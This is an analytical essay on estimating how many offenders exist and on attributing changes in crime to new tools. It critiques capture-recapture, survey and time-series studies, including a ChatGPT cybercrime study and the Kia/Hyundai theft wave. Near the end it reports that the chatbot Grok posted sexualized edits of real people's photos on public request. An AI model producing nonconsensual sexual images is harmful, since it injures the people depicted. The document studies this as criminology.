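*Estimating Prevalence of Illicit Drug Use in Yunnan, China, 2011–15* gives a sensible reason for ignoring people caught three or more times, which is that people the police rarely identify are more like those they never identify. This choice can change the estimate a lot. Böhning and van der Heijden describe a list of 3,346 methamphetamine users who had contacted treatment centres in Bangkok, 3,114 of them once and 163 twice. Zelterman's estimator gives 33,664 users and Chao's gives 33,091. A Poisson model fitted to all the counts, including a few people with ten or more contacts, gives only 15,325.

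### Two applications to police and court records

Van der Heijden, Cruyff and van Houwelingen (2003), in *Estimating the Size of a Criminal Population from Police Records*, estimated how many people illegally owned guns in five Dutch police regions. Police there caught 2,561 people once, 72 twice and 5 three times in 1998 and 1999. The researchers used each person's age, sex, region and criminal history to estimate that person's chance of being caught. Someone with a one-in-four chance counted as four owners, three of whom the police missed. Adding up these counts gave an estimate of 62,722 illegal owners (95 percent interval 43,973 to 81,471), of whom police had caught about 4 percent.

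Leaving out the personal details lowered the estimate to 44,201, because treating different people as identical biases the result downward. With the details included, the team found no sign of further differences between offenders, and their interviews and arrest reports suggested that police weren't treating known owners very differently. They had no information on whether owners became more careful after an arrest. The estimate covers only people whom police could conceivably catch, so it excludes someone who keeps a gun buried and never touches it.

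*Bayesian analysis of one‐inflated models for elusive population size estimation* (Tuoto, Di Cecco and Tancredi, 2022) estimates the total number of people exploiting prostitution in Italy under several assumptions. Italian prosecutors charged 2,740 people with this crime in 2014, 2,269 of them only once. Some of the paper's models allow for people who would have been charged again but weren't, for instance because they were in prison or had learned to avoid the police.

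| Method | Estimate if a charge changes nothing | Estimate if some people avoid a second charge |
|---|---|---|
| Poisson (all offenders alike) | 7,210 | 3,895 |
| Geometric (offenders differ) | 13,332 | 8,182 |
| Negative binomial (a more flexible version) | 89,140 | 19,566 |
| Chao | 9,851 | |
| Zelterman | 10,030 | |

The highest estimate is 23 times the lowest, although both come from the same list of people. The model that gave 19,566 fitted the data best, but its interval runs from about 6,200 to 71,700 and the researchers advise caution in using it. Chao's figure isn't a safe minimum either. If people avoid a second charge, f2 (the number charged exactly twice) is too small, and the figure can be higher than the true number of offenders.

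### What a falling barrier does to these estimates

When a tool lowers the skill barrier, entrants may be much easier or harder to catch than established offenders. In a hypothetical example, 10,000 practised offenders average 0.05 arrests a year each before the tool arrives, and another 10,000 people then join them. In one version, the entrants are careless and average 0.5 arrests a year each. In the other, each entrant tries the offence once, out of curiosity, with a 5 percent chance of getting caught.

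| | Actual offenders | People caught | Chao's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tool | 10,000 | 488 | 10,000 |
| After, with careless entrants | 20,000 | 4,422 | 12,400 |
| After, with one-time entrants | 20,000 | 988 | 41,000 |

The number of offenders doubles in both versions. With careless entrants, the number of people caught rises ninefold, but Chao's estimate rises by only a quarter, because the entrants account for nearly all the repeat arrests and make offenders as a whole look easy to catch. With one-time entrants, the estimate quadruples, because they add 500 people caught once and nobody caught twice, which greatly increases the calculated number of uncaught offenders.

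The second error arises because someone who offends once can't be arrested for it on two separate occasions, so the Poisson distribution doesn't apply. Van der Heijden and colleagues suggest that the distribution is a reasonable approximation only if a person has at least about three opportunities to be caught. Many people who try an easy new tool will have fewer.

Arrest can also remove people from the pool, which makes the estimate too high. If five of the ten people caught twice among the 110 above had instead given up after their first arrest, the counts would be 105 caught once and 5 caught twice, and the estimate would jump from 610 to about 1,210. Prison has the same effect. If police watch people more closely after arresting them, the extra repeat arrests make the estimate too low.

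Mistakes in the records can also lower the estimate. Entering one arrest twice or mistaking two people for one creates a false repeat. Baldassarini, Chiariello and Tuoto (2019), in *Estimating Criminal Populations from Administrative Registers*, matched suspects by birth date, birthplace and sex because their Italian records had no names. They estimated the rate of chance matches for drug crimes at about 1.4 percent. Correcting for these raised their estimate of the number of drug offenders in 2013 only slightly, from 181,460 to 184,509. The error could be larger in online data, because usernames identify people much less reliably than birth dates do.

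Finally, N may change during the count. Xu and Cowen (2011) note that researchers often use methods for a fixed population even when people are joining and leaving. Suppose there are 1,000 offenders when police compile the first list. By the second list, 500 have quit and 1,500 have joined, making 2,000. If each list covers a tenth of the offenders active at the time, the lists hold 100 and 200 people, with about five people on both. The two-list formula gives 4,000, although only 2,500 people offended in total.

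With a single list, by contrast, the estimate for the year tends to be too low, because offenders who start late in the year resemble those who are hard to catch. Someone who starts in November has little time to be arrested even once that year. Separate estimates for shorter periods before and after the tool's arrival would reduce this problem, but each would rest on fewer repeat arrests.

### Asking people whether they have offended

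Surveys can reach offenders unknown to the police, but people may lie, and those who offend most may be the least likely to take part. The survey question also has to match the offence. According to *Behind the Deepfake* (2024), 8 percent of people surveyed in the UK had made deepfakes, but that category includes harmless ones.

For rare offences, false admissions can be a bigger problem than false denials. Suppose that one adult in a thousand commits an offence and admits it, and that 1 percent of respondents say yes by mistake or as a joke. The survey will show a rate of 1.1 percent, eleven times the true rate. In a country of 50 million adults, the estimate would be 550,000 offenders instead of 50,000.

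Multiplying a survey percentage by a national population can hide other errors too. *Estimating the economic burden attributable to online only child sexual abuse offenders* assumes that 10 percent of people engage in online sexual solicitation of adolescents, made up of 7 percent of males and 3 percent of females. It applies these shares to people aged 18 to 46 in England and Wales, then multiplies by 2.9 percent for online-only offending to get 22,505 men and 9,522 women. But 7 percent of males and 3 percent of females would be about 5 percent of the population, not 10. If the 10 percent is right, the final figures should be about twice as high.

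Researchers try to get more honest answers with indirect questions. In a list experiment, one random group sees a list of harmless activities and reports only how many apply to them. A second group sees the same list with the sensitive activity added. Nobody has to admit to anything in particular, and the difference between the two averages estimates how many people do the sensitive thing. In *The Effect of a Wordless, Animated, Social Media Video Intervention*, a trial from the COVID-19 pandemic, the added item was an intention to go out with friends that week. The averages for people who had watched the video were 2.20 with that item and 2.03 without it:

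**2.20 − 2.03 = 0.17, or about 17 percent**

The harmless items add a lot of random variation, which can hide a rare behaviour. *Exposure to wartime sexual violence in Bosnia and Herzegovina* used a list experiment to estimate that 2.4 percent of respondents had been victims, with a 95 percent interval from −5.4 to 10.2 percent. Suppose 1 percent of people commit an offence. Estimating that share to within half a percentage point takes about 1,500 honest respondents with a direct question, but about 600,000 with a list experiment if the number of items people report has a standard deviation of one.

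Some designs collect more information from each respondent. *Novel approaches to estimating abortion incidence* describes a double version, in which each group sees the extra item on one of two lists, so everyone contributes to both halves of the comparison. Gaia (2019), in *The Longitudinal Item Count Technique*, proposes giving both lists to the same people in different survey waves. This works only if their answers about the harmless items would have stayed the same between waves. Neither version helps if people misunderstand the task, and Jerke, Johann and colleagues (2019) report growing doubts about whether indirect questions work as intended. For most of the offences here, a large anonymous survey with a direct, specific question is probably better.

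### Counting accounts

Seized and leaked databases can list every account on a criminal service, but the number of accounts can differ from the number of offenders. One person may open several accounts, for instance after a ban, and several people may share one. Many account holders never commit the offence. Alex Kigerl, a criminologist at Washington State University, examined leaked data from two carding forums, which are sites for trading stolen credit card information. Thousands of the users were looking for free tutorials on hacking and identity theft, according to the university's *No honor among cyber thieves*.

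Correcting for duplicate accounts and accounts that never paid can greatly reduce an estimate of the number of offenders. Suppose a database has 100,000 accounts, of which 20,000 ever paid for anything, and each paying customer holds an average of 1.25 of those paying accounts. The service then had 16,000 paying customers, some of whom may never have used what they bought. The same caution applies to published customer numbers for phishing kits and attack services, and to lists of ransomware affiliates.

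Counting accounts can also miss people. *Swiped* (2020), a study of the internal data of a shop for stolen cards, explains that such shops often sell cards on commission for many suppliers. A count of shops would therefore miss most of the sellers, and none of them would appear in a count of customers.

Forum members are easier to count because much of the information is public, but some members only read, and some active offenders may never join. *A large-scale longitudinal structured dataset of the dark web cryptomarket Evolution (2014-2015)* (2023) could match only 60.6 percent of that market's vendors to an account on its forum. The matched vendors made 74.6 percent of recorded sales, so large sellers were easier to find on the forum than small ones. New offenders are likely to start small, so a forum count is more likely to miss them. Counting only members who post excludes silent readers,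 including any who are offenders.

Outside observers seem to measure trade more accurately than the number of people involved. Stinenbosch (2019) compared methods for estimating activity on dark-web markets with one market's seized database, and found that the methods predicted transactions and revenue well enough to identify prominent vendors. Such estimates help measure how much offending goes on, but they are much less useful for detecting many newcomers who each bought something once.

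Police and hackers don't choose databases at random. Haslebacher, Onaolapo and Stringhini (2016) point out that studies of carding forums often relied on data from forums that had already shut down. A forum that attracted enough attention to be closed may have had unusually many members or unusually careless ones.

### Comparing two imperfect counts

As with offences, a count that misses most offenders can still show how fast their number is growing, as long as it misses the same share each time. The Dutch ransomware study shows why the share must stay the same, although it compares groups of victims instead of two dates. Its three lists together held 57 attacks on large companies, 88 on medium-sized ones and 332 on small ones. Meurs and colleagues estimated the true totals at 138, 219 and 2,705. The lists covered about 40 percent of attacks on both large and medium-sized companies, so the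 ratio between those raw counts, 1.5, is close to the estimated ratio of 1.6. But they covered only 12 percent of attacks on small companies. As a result, the raw counts suggest 3.8 times as many attacks on small companies as on medium-sized ones, while the estimates suggest 12 times as many. The estimate of 12 times is itself uncertain, because adding one more link between lists to the model raised the estimate of unrecorded attacks on small companies from 2,373 to 11,978.

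The lists may cover entrants, like the small companies, at a different rate from everybody else. A researcher can sometimes deal with this by calculating separate ratios for comparable groups, such as people with and without previous convictions. If there is good reason to think that entrants are easier to catch and that they offend repeatedly, the raw count and Chao's estimate can also serve as rough upper and lower limits on the change. With the careless entrants above, the raw count rose ninefold and Chao's estimate rose by a quarter, while the true increase was twofold. That range is wide, but it rules out a fall in the number of offenders.

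Errors that add a fixed amount don't cancel in a ratio. In the survey with 1 percent false admissions, if real offenders doubled from 0.1 to 0.2 percent of adults, the measured figure would rise from 1.1 to 1.2 percent, an apparent increase of only 9 percent.

Small numbers are another limit. If police catch about 100 people once and about 10 twice in each of two years, random variation alone could easily make one year's estimate of N two and a half times the other's, so researchers could not tell a real doubling from no change.

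A ratio doesn't help if the tool moves offending somewhere the count doesn't cover. People who once had to join a forum to learn how to make a fake sexual image can now download an app. The forum may lose members while the number of people making such images grows, and correcting the membership figures won't account for those who never joined.

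## Attributing a change to a tool

To attribute an increase in offences or offenders to a tool, a researcher has to estimate how many there would have been without it. Nobody can observe that number, so even a perfect count of what did happen isn't enough to explain the change. In the main research designs, the estimate comes from the earlier trend, an unaffected group, places the tool barely reached, a combination of unaffected data series, or a period after the tool was removed.

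| Design | What it needs | Reporting changes it cancels | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interrupted time series | A long series on both sides of a precisely dated event | A constant recording rate, or one that drifts steadily | Something else changed at about the same time |
| Difference-in-differences | An unaffected group that was following the same trend | Changes that affect both groups by the same factor | Offenders switch between the groups, or the trends would have diverged anyway |
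| Variation in exposure | Places that the tool reached to different degrees, for reasons unrelated to crime | Changes common to all the places | More exposed places differ in other ways |
| Synthetic control | Many unaffected series and a long period before the event | Changes shared with the series in the mix | No mix resembles the affected series, or one matches it by luck |
| Removal of the tool | A dated removal that was not a response to a spike in offending | A constant recording rate, or more with a comparison group | People keep what they learned or find a substitute |

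### One series and one date

An interrupted time series needs the least data, which makes it tempting for tools that reach everybody at once. The researcher fits one straight line to the counts before a dated event and another to the counts after it:

**Y = β0 + β1·time + β2·event + β3·time since event**

Y is the count in a given week, and "event" is 0 before the date and 1 afterwards. β0 is the starting level, β1 is the weekly growth before the event, β2 is the jump at the event, and β3 is the change in weekly growth after it. The method assumes that the earlier trend would have continued if the event hadn't happened. A constant recording rate doesn't create a false effect, and a slow rise in the rate is mostly included in β1. But if the recording rate changes abruptly around the date, that change will look like an effect of the event.

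Luu and Samuel (2025), in *Exposing the Impact of GenAI for Cybercrime*, applied this method to the release of ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. They took one series from AbuseIPDB, where server operators report the IP addresses that attacks come from, and another from Chainabuse, where people report cryptocurrency scams.

| | AbuseIPDB | Chainabuse |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly count | Reported malicious addresses | Reported crypto scams |
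| Period | January 2022 to October 2023 | January 2021 to October 2023 |
| Starting level (β0) | 3,931,000 | 529 |
| Weekly growth before the release (β1) | 14,110 | 4.2 |
| Jump at the release (β2) | 1,120,000 | 722 |
| Change in weekly growth (β3) | −16,670 | +10.2 |

After the jumps, reported addresses were about 24 percent above the old trend and scam reports were about 76 percent above it. Luu and Samuel conclude that the release is associated with more cybercrime but caution that other factors could have influenced the counts. Given the details, that caution seems to deserve more weight than the conclusion.

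If ChatGPT lowered a barrier, one would expect a small change at first and faster growth later, because offenders had to sign up, find a use for it and put the result to work, and others would have followed over the next months. The address series instead shows a large jump and then, if anything, a decline. Luu and Samuel call the decline trivial beside the jump, but they are comparing a weekly change with a one-off change. At 16,670 a week, the decline adds up to about 790,000 by the end of October 2023, which would leave the count only 330,000 above the old trend, though the estimate is imprecise and the true decline could be zero. They suggest that public awareness and better defences brought the numbers down. That may be so, but if we accept this explanation, almost any pattern after the jump would fit the hypothesis.

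The address count also depends on who is reporting. According to AbuseIPDB's *Frequently Asked Questions*, operators can set up their servers to report attacks automatically, and the site asks them to report a persistent attacker about once a day, so one address can enter the data many times. A free account can make 1,000 requests a day. At that rate, 160 new accounts could produce the entire jump of 1.12 million a week if each reported addresses that nobody else had. In practice it would take more accounts, because many servers see the same attackers, but thousands of websites and companies use the service. Luu and Samuel don't give the number of accounts reporting before and after the release, so their results can't show whether the number of attackers or the number of reporters increased. Their series also contains only one December, right after the release, so the regression would count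 any seasonal rise as an effect of the chatbot.

Chainabuse's growth is easier to trace, and it is a bigger problem for attribution. TRM Labs launched the site in May 2022 with hundreds of reports, according to *TRM Announces Launch of Chainabuse, the Multi-Chain Scam Reporting Tool* (2022). Luu and Samuel's series begins 16 months before that, so the early part must consist of reports first made elsewhere or filed later about older events. An older site, BitcoinAbuse, began redirecting its users to Chainabuse in June 2023. In October, TRM Labs (2023) announced that it had bought BitcoinAbuse and combined the two sets of reports. By then it counted nearly 500,000 reports, probably including those from BitcoinAbuse. The redirection came too late to cause a jump in November 2022, but it could explain why reports grew faster afterwards.

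The jump in Chainabuse reports may partly reflect people switching from BitcoinAbuse. *Sorting Out the Bad Seeds* (Gomez, van Liebergen and colleagues, 2024) collected most of BitcoinAbuse's reports and estimated what share it had for each year. Scaling up its figures gives about 67,000 reports in 2022, or 1,290 a week, and about 14,000 between January and early June 2023, or roughly 630 a week. BitcoinAbuse therefore lost around 650 reports a week, nearly as many as the 722 that Chainabuse gained. Switching is only a possible explanation, because the annual totals don't show when the decline began and the Chainabuse series may already contain some of the same reports. Still, it would be strange for BitcoinAbuse's weekly reports to halve if ChatGPT had set off a wave of crypto scams.

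The Chainabuse figures are also inconsistent. In this kind of regression, the weekly values on the fitted lines should sum to the total number of reports. The AbuseIPDB values do, to within 2 percent, but the Chainabuse values sum to about 163,000, while Luu and Samuel give the total as 281,115.

A change some months before a tool's release can create a false jump. Suppose a site receives 1,000 reports a week for 80 weeks and then 2,000 a week because it has gained users. In week 100 a new tool comes out and has no effect. Fitting the regression to 145 weeks, with the break at week 100, gives a jump of about 315 reports a week, large enough to pass the usual test of statistical significance. The line before week 100 is straight and can't follow the earlier step, so the method assigns part of that step to the tool. Chainabuse launched about six months before ChatGPT, and that timing could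 produce this error.

FTX, one of the largest cryptocurrency exchanges, also filed for bankruptcy on November 11, 2022, less than three weeks before ChatGPT came out, and its customers lost access to their money. This gave fraudsters a chance to offer to recover the lost funds, and gave other people a new reason to be suspicious and report suspected scams. FTX's collapse could therefore have raised both the number of scams and the recording rate, and a regression with a single cutoff date can't separate these effects from ChatGPT's.

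Luu and Samuel also tried a second model, which allows for the price of Bitcoin and for similarity between neighbouring weeks. The estimated jump in scam reports barely changed, at 700, but its 95 percent interval widened from 416–1,028 to 58–1,342, and the faster growth afterwards was no longer distinguishable from zero. The price of Bitcoin is a poor measure of how many people had just lost money at FTX or heard about it on the news, and it doesn't capture a reporting site's popularity.

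The same data could support a stronger test. Counting only accounts that reported throughout both years would remove the effect of growth in users. Researchers could also compare phishing with repeated password guessing, which a chatbot should affect less because simple scripts automated it long ago. If reports of both rose equally, the cause was probably something they share, such as the site. Researchers could also rerun the regression with false dates, such as August 2022. If several of those dates produced similar jumps, the November jump would be weak evidence that the chatbot had an effect.

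### Adding a comparison group

Difference-in-differences uses an unaffected group to predict what would have happened to the affected one. In its multiplicative form, the calculation is the same as in the earlier comparison of AI-related reports with sextortion reports:

**Effect = (affected after ÷ affected before) ÷ (unaffected after ÷ unaffected before)**

Events such as the FTX collapse, like changes in recording, cancel out if they affect both groups by the same factor. It is hard to find two groups for which this is believable, but a wave of American car thefts provides an unusually good pair.

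Many Kia and Hyundai cars from the model years 2011 to 2021 have no engine immobilizer, a device that stops the engine from starting without the right key. *Challenging A Viral Vehicle Theft Dare* (Shapiro, 2023) puts the number on American roads at 9 million. Anyone who knew how could start one with a screwdriver and a phone charger. Teenagers in Milwaukee filmed themselves doing it, and in June 2022 the videos went viral. By July, far more people knew how to steal the cars, although the cars were no easier to steal than they had been in May.

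Rollins (2024), in *Information Spread through Social Media and Engagement in Crime*, compared thefts of these two makes with thefts of all others. The data came from journalists at Vice, who had asked the 100 largest US police departments for monthly figures from January 2021 to August 2023, and 63 departments supplied enough to use. Rollins left out Milwaukee, Denver and Los Angeles because thefts of Kias and Hyundais had already risen there before the videos spread. The averages for the other 60 cities, divided by how closely their residents are connected to Milwaukee on Facebook, are as follows:

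| Monthly thefts per 10,000 people | Before June 2022 | From June 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Kia and Hyundai, 34 closely connected cities | 0.22 | 1.76 |
| Other makes, same cities | 3.57 | 3.51 |
| Kia and Hyundai, 26 less connected cities | 0.17 | 0.75 |
| Other makes, same cities | 4.43 | 4.15 |

In the closely connected cities, thefts of Kias and Hyundais rose eightfold while thefts of other makes fell by 2 percent, which gives an estimated effect of about 8.1 times. In the less connected cities, the same calculation gives 4.7. Rollins's regression also adjusts for temperature and unemployment, and gives more weight to cities with many thefts. The estimated average effect across all 60 cities is 7.6, a rise of 656 percent. The standard error implies a range of roughly 6.4 to 8.9. Rollins estimates that the videos led to about 64,000 additional thefts in these cities over 15 months.

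The percentage is so high partly because these thefts had been rare, and the threshold model predicts the largest proportional increases for rare crimes. Total car theft rose by 39 percent in the closely connected cities and 7 percent in the others.

This reading depends on the assumption that the two kinds of theft would have followed parallel trends if the videos hadn't spread. Nobody can check that directly, but they moved in parallel for the 17 months before June 2022. Google searches for "Kia boys", the name the teenagers used, surged around June 1, about a month before searches for "Kia theft", so news of the thefts probably didn't create the interest in the videos. Chicago police recorded 551 thefts of Kias and Hyundais in the first half of 2022 and 6,250 in the second, according to USAFacts' *Car thefts are rising. Is a TikTok challenge to blame?* (2023). Thefts in Milwaukee, only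 90 miles away, had peaked almost a year earlier.

Leaving out the three cities is sensible because people there apparently already knew the technique, although this reason is less clear for Denver. USAFacts found that thefts of other makes had also doubled in Denver, so something besides knowledge about Kias probably contributed. Leaving out Milwaukee almost certainly lowers the estimate of how many thefts the technique caused in total, because the city's wave of thefts started in late 2020. The design instead measures the effect of the viral videos in places where few thieves already knew the technique.

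Changes in reporting are unlikely to explain a rise this large. Owners notice when their car is gone, insurers generally want a police report before they pay, and the registration shows the make. If police were already recording 80 percent of thefts, perfect recording would raise the count by only a quarter. A new online reporting form would also affect every make. These checks work less well for sexual images or phishing, because victims may never know about the offence.

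Insurance records are a second source of evidence. Verisk, which sells data to insurers, also linked the trend to a rise in thefts of the two makes. It is reassuring that the police and insurance data agree, but they aren't independent if owners file a police report in order to make a claim.

Displacement is a bigger threat to this design, because a theft that shifts from one group to the other raises one count and lowers the other. Suppose thieves in a city steal 100 Hondas and 10 Kias a month, and then 20 of the Honda thefts become Kia thefts because Kias are easier to steal. The city now loses 80 Hondas and 30 Kias a month. Kia thefts have tripled and Honda thefts have fallen by a fifth, so the formula gives a rise of 275 percent, although total car theft hasn't changed.

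The averages in the table put a rough limit on how much of the rise in Kia and Hyundai thefts came from thieves switching from other makes. In the closely connected cities, thefts of other makes fell by 0.06 per 10,000 people. Even if switching caused that whole fall, it would explain only 4 percent of the rise. In the less connected cities, the fall was 0.28 against a rise of 0.58, so switching could account for nearly half. It could account for more if thefts of other makes were rising for a separate reason and the switching hid that rise.

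Rollins thinks the spillover ran in the opposite direction. In the regression, thefts of other makes rose about 20 percent more in the closely connected cities than in the less connected ones, perhaps because the police were overstretched or because new thieves started stealing other makes too. That would make the main estimate too low. But in the simple averages the gap is only 5 percent, so the 20 percent figure depends a good deal on how the regression weights the cities.

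### Using differences in exposure

When a tool reaches everyone, there may be no unaffected group, but the tool may still affect some places sooner or more strongly than others. Researchers can then compare places by their exposure, as long as exposure varies for reasons unrelated to crime.

Rollins scored each city's ties to Milwaukee's county by the number of Facebook friendships between the two places, relative to the number of Facebook users in both. These ties existed before the videos went viral, and people in cities with higher scores later searched more for "Kia boys". With the cities split at the median score, the regression estimates that Kia and Hyundai thefts rose 704 percent in the more connected group and 421 percent in the other. The factor by which thefts rose was therefore about 54 percent larger in the more connected group, with an interval of roughly 11 to 115 percent.

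A comparison by exposure leaves out any effect the tool had everywhere. Thefts in the less connected cities quintupled, and the difference between the groups excludes that increase. The 54 percent is good evidence that information from Milwaukee mattered, but it is a poor estimate of the videos' total effect.

Exposure has the advantage of working with data that don't distinguish between makes of car. Rollins made the same comparison using FBI records from 825 police departments for 2021 and 2022. In the months after the videos spread, total car theft rose 22 percent more in closely connected cities, and arrests for it rose 16 percent more, or about 0.7 extra arrests per city per month. The sample includes only departments that reported every month. The FBI was changing how it collected crime data at the time, and a department that started reporting partway through would have shown a false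 rise in crime.

The estimated changes in violent crime, drug crime, burglary and other theft are all close to zero, and the interval for burglary rules out a fall of more than about 2 percent. So there is little sign that burglars had switched to stealing cars. These results also count against the simpler explanation that crime in general was rising faster in cities with ties to Milwaukee. Recorded vandalism rose by 6 percent, probably because a failed attempt to steal a car leaves a broken window.

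Such cities are also larger than the rest and have slightly more crime, and in the FBI sample the Black share of their population is about twice as high. The results held up when Rollins allowed the videos' effect to vary with poverty, income, population density and several other factors, though in two cases the estimate for Kia and Hyundai thefts became less certain. The effect is concentrated in the most connected cities. Compared with the least connected quarter of cities, car theft rose 28 percent more in the most connected quarter, 12 percent more in the second, and no more in the third.

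Facebook ties may reflect more than exposure to videos, since people with friends in Milwaukee also visit, call and hear gossip. Some of the extra thefts may come from one person showing another what to do. The skill would still be spreading, but the claim that it spread through online video would be weaker. The spread was also uneven, as USAFacts found at least eight cities where thefts of the two makes hardly changed.

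### New thieves or busier ones?

Counts of stolen cars can't separate an increase in the number of offenders (N) from an increase in how often each offends (f). Arrest records help a little because they concern people, although police can arrest the same person more than once. Police made an arrest in only about 9 percent of car thefts in 2022, so someone could easily steal many cars without being arrested. Arrests rose by an estimated 16 percent and thefts by an estimated 22 percent. The smaller rise in arrests might mean that some thieves were stealing more cars, or it may be chance, because the intervals overlap so much (about 6 to 28 percent for arrests and 10 to 36 percent for thefts).

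The ages of those arrested are more informative, and they suggest that new people began stealing cars. In closely connected cities, arrests for car theft rose relative to other cities by 33 percent among people aged 18 to 25, 27 percent among minors, and 13 percent among those aged 26 to 30. The estimate for ages 31 to 35 was 6 percent and not distinguishable from zero. The median age at arrest had been 31 before the videos, so if established thieves had merely become busier, arrests should have risen at their ages too. Rollins attributes the rise mainly to men aged 18 to 25, but the estimates for minors and young adults are too imprecise to say which group responded more.

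Young people may be easier to catch than adults, which would inflate their share of arrests. The exposure comparison removes this bias as long as young people are equally easy to catch in both groups of cities. The bias would remain if police in the hardest-hit cities had started looking for teenagers in Kias.

The age pattern has a second possible cause, which is that the videos gave people a reason to steal a car as well as showing them how. Fortune (2023) calls the thefts "performance crime", because teenagers were looking for ways to go viral. In terms of the threshold model, the barrier fell and the expected gain rose in the same month. Rollins thinks attention was probably the main incentive, since there was no matching rise in crimes that use a stolen car or make money from it. Rollins also acknowledges that the data can't separate young people's greater exposure to the videos from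 their greater taste for risk.

The 656 percent is therefore an upper limit on the effect of the instructions alone, assuming that the prospect of fame didn't deter anyone. It is hard to guess how much smaller the true effect was. Milwaukee's experience suggests that knowledge spreading locally can greatly increase thefts. Kias and Hyundais made up 6 percent of the cars stolen there in 2019 and 71 percent in April 2021, more than a year before the videos became a national craze. But teenagers there may already have been showing off to each other.

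### Building a comparison from several series

When no single unaffected group resembles the affected one, synthetic control combines several, weighting them so that their average matches the affected group's data before the event. The average after the event, using the same weights, estimates what would have happened to the affected group without it.

In an invented example, a forum has 120, 130 and 140 active offenders in the three months before a new tool arrives there. Over the same months, one unaffected forum has 80, 100 and 90, and another has 160, 160 and 190. Neither is much like the first forum, but giving each a weight of one half produces exactly 120, 130 and 140. In the month after the tool arrives, the unaffected forums have 100 and 200, so the first forum would be predicted to have 150 without the tool. If it actually has 300, the estimated effect is a doubling.

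Three months of data are far too few for a real study. With enough forums to choose from, some weighted average of them will match a short series by luck and then predict badly. A match over several years is more convincing because the average has to reproduce many rises and falls. The method also can't match a series that lies outside the range of all the others. If the affected forum is the largest of its kind, no weighted average of smaller ones will reach its level. Using growth rates instead of counts can avoid this problem.

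To judge whether a gap could be due to chance, researchers apply the same procedure to each unaffected series, as if the tool had arrived there, and compare the resulting gaps with the real one. If the real gap is the largest of 20, the probability of that happening by chance is about 1 in 20. With only four comparison series, this probability can't be lower than 1 in 5, so a handful of forums or countries can't provide strong evidence, however large the change.

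A change in reporting cancels out of a synthetic control estimate if it affects the mix of comparison series in the same proportion as the series being studied. A new law that covers only sexual deepfakes could therefore bias the estimate through its effect on reporting if the comparison series are other offences. Counts of forum posts avoid this problem because they don't depend on victims reporting offences, and researchers have applied synthetic control to such counts from deepfake forums.

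Unaffected comparison series are hard to find for a tool such as ChatGPT, which became available in most countries at once. Other offences are one option, but general-purpose tools may help people commit those too. If the tool also raises the comparison series, the method subtracts part of the effect it is supposed to measure.

### Taking the tool away

If a tool causes offending, removing it should reduce offending. The clearest examples of removal are police takedowns of services that sell attacks. A removal has the advantage of happening on an exact date, often one that offenders didn't expect, whereas people usually adopt a new tool gradually.

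The date of a takedown still has to be unrelated to the level of crime. Police tend to act when an offence has peaked, and counts usually fall after a peak even without intervention. A takedown also usually involves arrests and publicity, which may frighten offenders who never used the service. The fall in offences then reflects deterrence as well as the return of the skill barrier. If the count comes from the service's own records, the data end when the service closes, and offences by customers who moved to a competitor are not counted.

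The fall in offending after a tool is removed can also understate the tool's effect, because people may keep what they learned from it. Suppose an offence happens 1,000 times a year before a tool arrives, 3,000 times while it is available and 2,000 times after its removal. The tool raised offending by 2,000 a year, but removing it lowered offending by only 1,000. The other 1,000 offences come from people who no longer need the tool, or who gained the motive and contacts to continue while they had it.

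Some removals affect only one country. Italy lost access to ChatGPT for about four weeks in spring 2023, after its data protection authority objected to how OpenAI handled personal data. In principle, researchers could compare cybercrime from Italy with cybercrime from elsewhere before, during and after those weeks. They would need to know where the attackers were, since offenders in Italy can attack victims anywhere. Also, anyone in Italy with software that disguises their location could have kept using ChatGPT.

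The car theft videos were even harder to remove. Shapiro describes how the National Insurance Crime Bureau, an insurers' group, asked social media companies to take them down. TikTok removed such videos, but new ones kept appearing, and Fortune reported that new waves of thefts followed. The trend also spread on Instagram, according to Vice's *‘Kia Boys’ Trend Fueling Nationwide Crime Wave Is Running Rampant on Instagram*. Even if every video had been removed, people who had already watched one would still have known the trick, which takes seconds to explain.

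Fixing the cars is a better experiment. By May 2023 the manufacturers had issued software updates to make existing cars harder to steal, and new models came with immobilizers. A fix raises the skill barrier again without reducing the attention a successful thief can win, so it could help separate the effect of the easy technique from the effect of the attention, which the videos combined. If thefts of repaired cars collapsed while the videos remained popular, that would show that thieves had needed the easy technique, whatever their motive.

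Comparing repaired with unrepaired cars can overstate the update's effect, though. Owners who get the update promptly may also park in garages more often, and thieves can switch to cars that are still vulnerable. Suppose two equal groups of cars each suffer 100 thefts a month. After one group receives the update, its thefts fall to 20 and the other group's rise to 180. Repaired cars are now stolen 89 percent less often than unrepaired ones, but the total is still 200. Comparing total thefts between cities where many owners had the update and cities where few did would reveal this shift.

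Rollins's data end in August 2023, too early to settle the matter. The effect of the videos levelled off after about eight months, in early 2023. That could be an early result of repairs and steering-wheel locks, or the videos may by then have reached most of the people likely to act on them. A thief also may not be able to tell from outside whether a car has the update. If so, the count of stolen cars would fall after the repairs even though just as many people were still breaking windows and trying to steal cars.

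## Sexual images made without consent

Sexual images made without consent are harder to study than the car thefts because the tools have changed several times in under a decade, they work on a photograph of anyone, and many victims never learn that an image exists. But the offence has few obstacles besides skill, so if a falling skill barrier increases the number of offenders for any crime, it should do so for this one.

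### From the darkroom to a public request

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, trace fake sexual images back to composites made in darkrooms and later in editing software such as Photoshop. A convincing fake took time and practice. Face-swap software then automated part of the work, but Cui, Wu and Zhang explain in *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) that it still required substantial technical expertise. A small number of skilled people made the images, mostly of famous women.

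The skill required fell again from 2022 onwards, when image generators that people could download and run at home became available. Hobbyists trained small add-on files that make a generator reproduce a particular person's likeness, and shared them on public websites. Whoever trains such a file does the hard part once for everyone who downloads it, much as whoever writes a phishing kit does the programming for every buyer. "Nudify" websites and apps removed most of the remaining skill barrier, since their customers only have to supply a photograph and click a button.

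Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's AI company built into the social network X, began offering image editing to all users in December 2025, according to a Virginia lawsuit described by Rankin (2026) in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) point out in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* that people previously had to find a tool, obtain a photograph, generate the image in private and publish it somewhere else. On X, one public request replaced all four steps, and the chatbot posted the result in the same conversation.

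This last change had little to do with skill. Anyone who could write such a request could already have used a nudify site, and in the threshold model, lowering a barrier that nearly everyone is already above adds few people. Grok removed the cost and the effort of finding a tool. Many people may also have learned from it that such tools existed. *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025), by the American child-safety nonprofit Thorn, had found that only 41 percent of people aged 13 to 20 knew the term "deepfake nudes".

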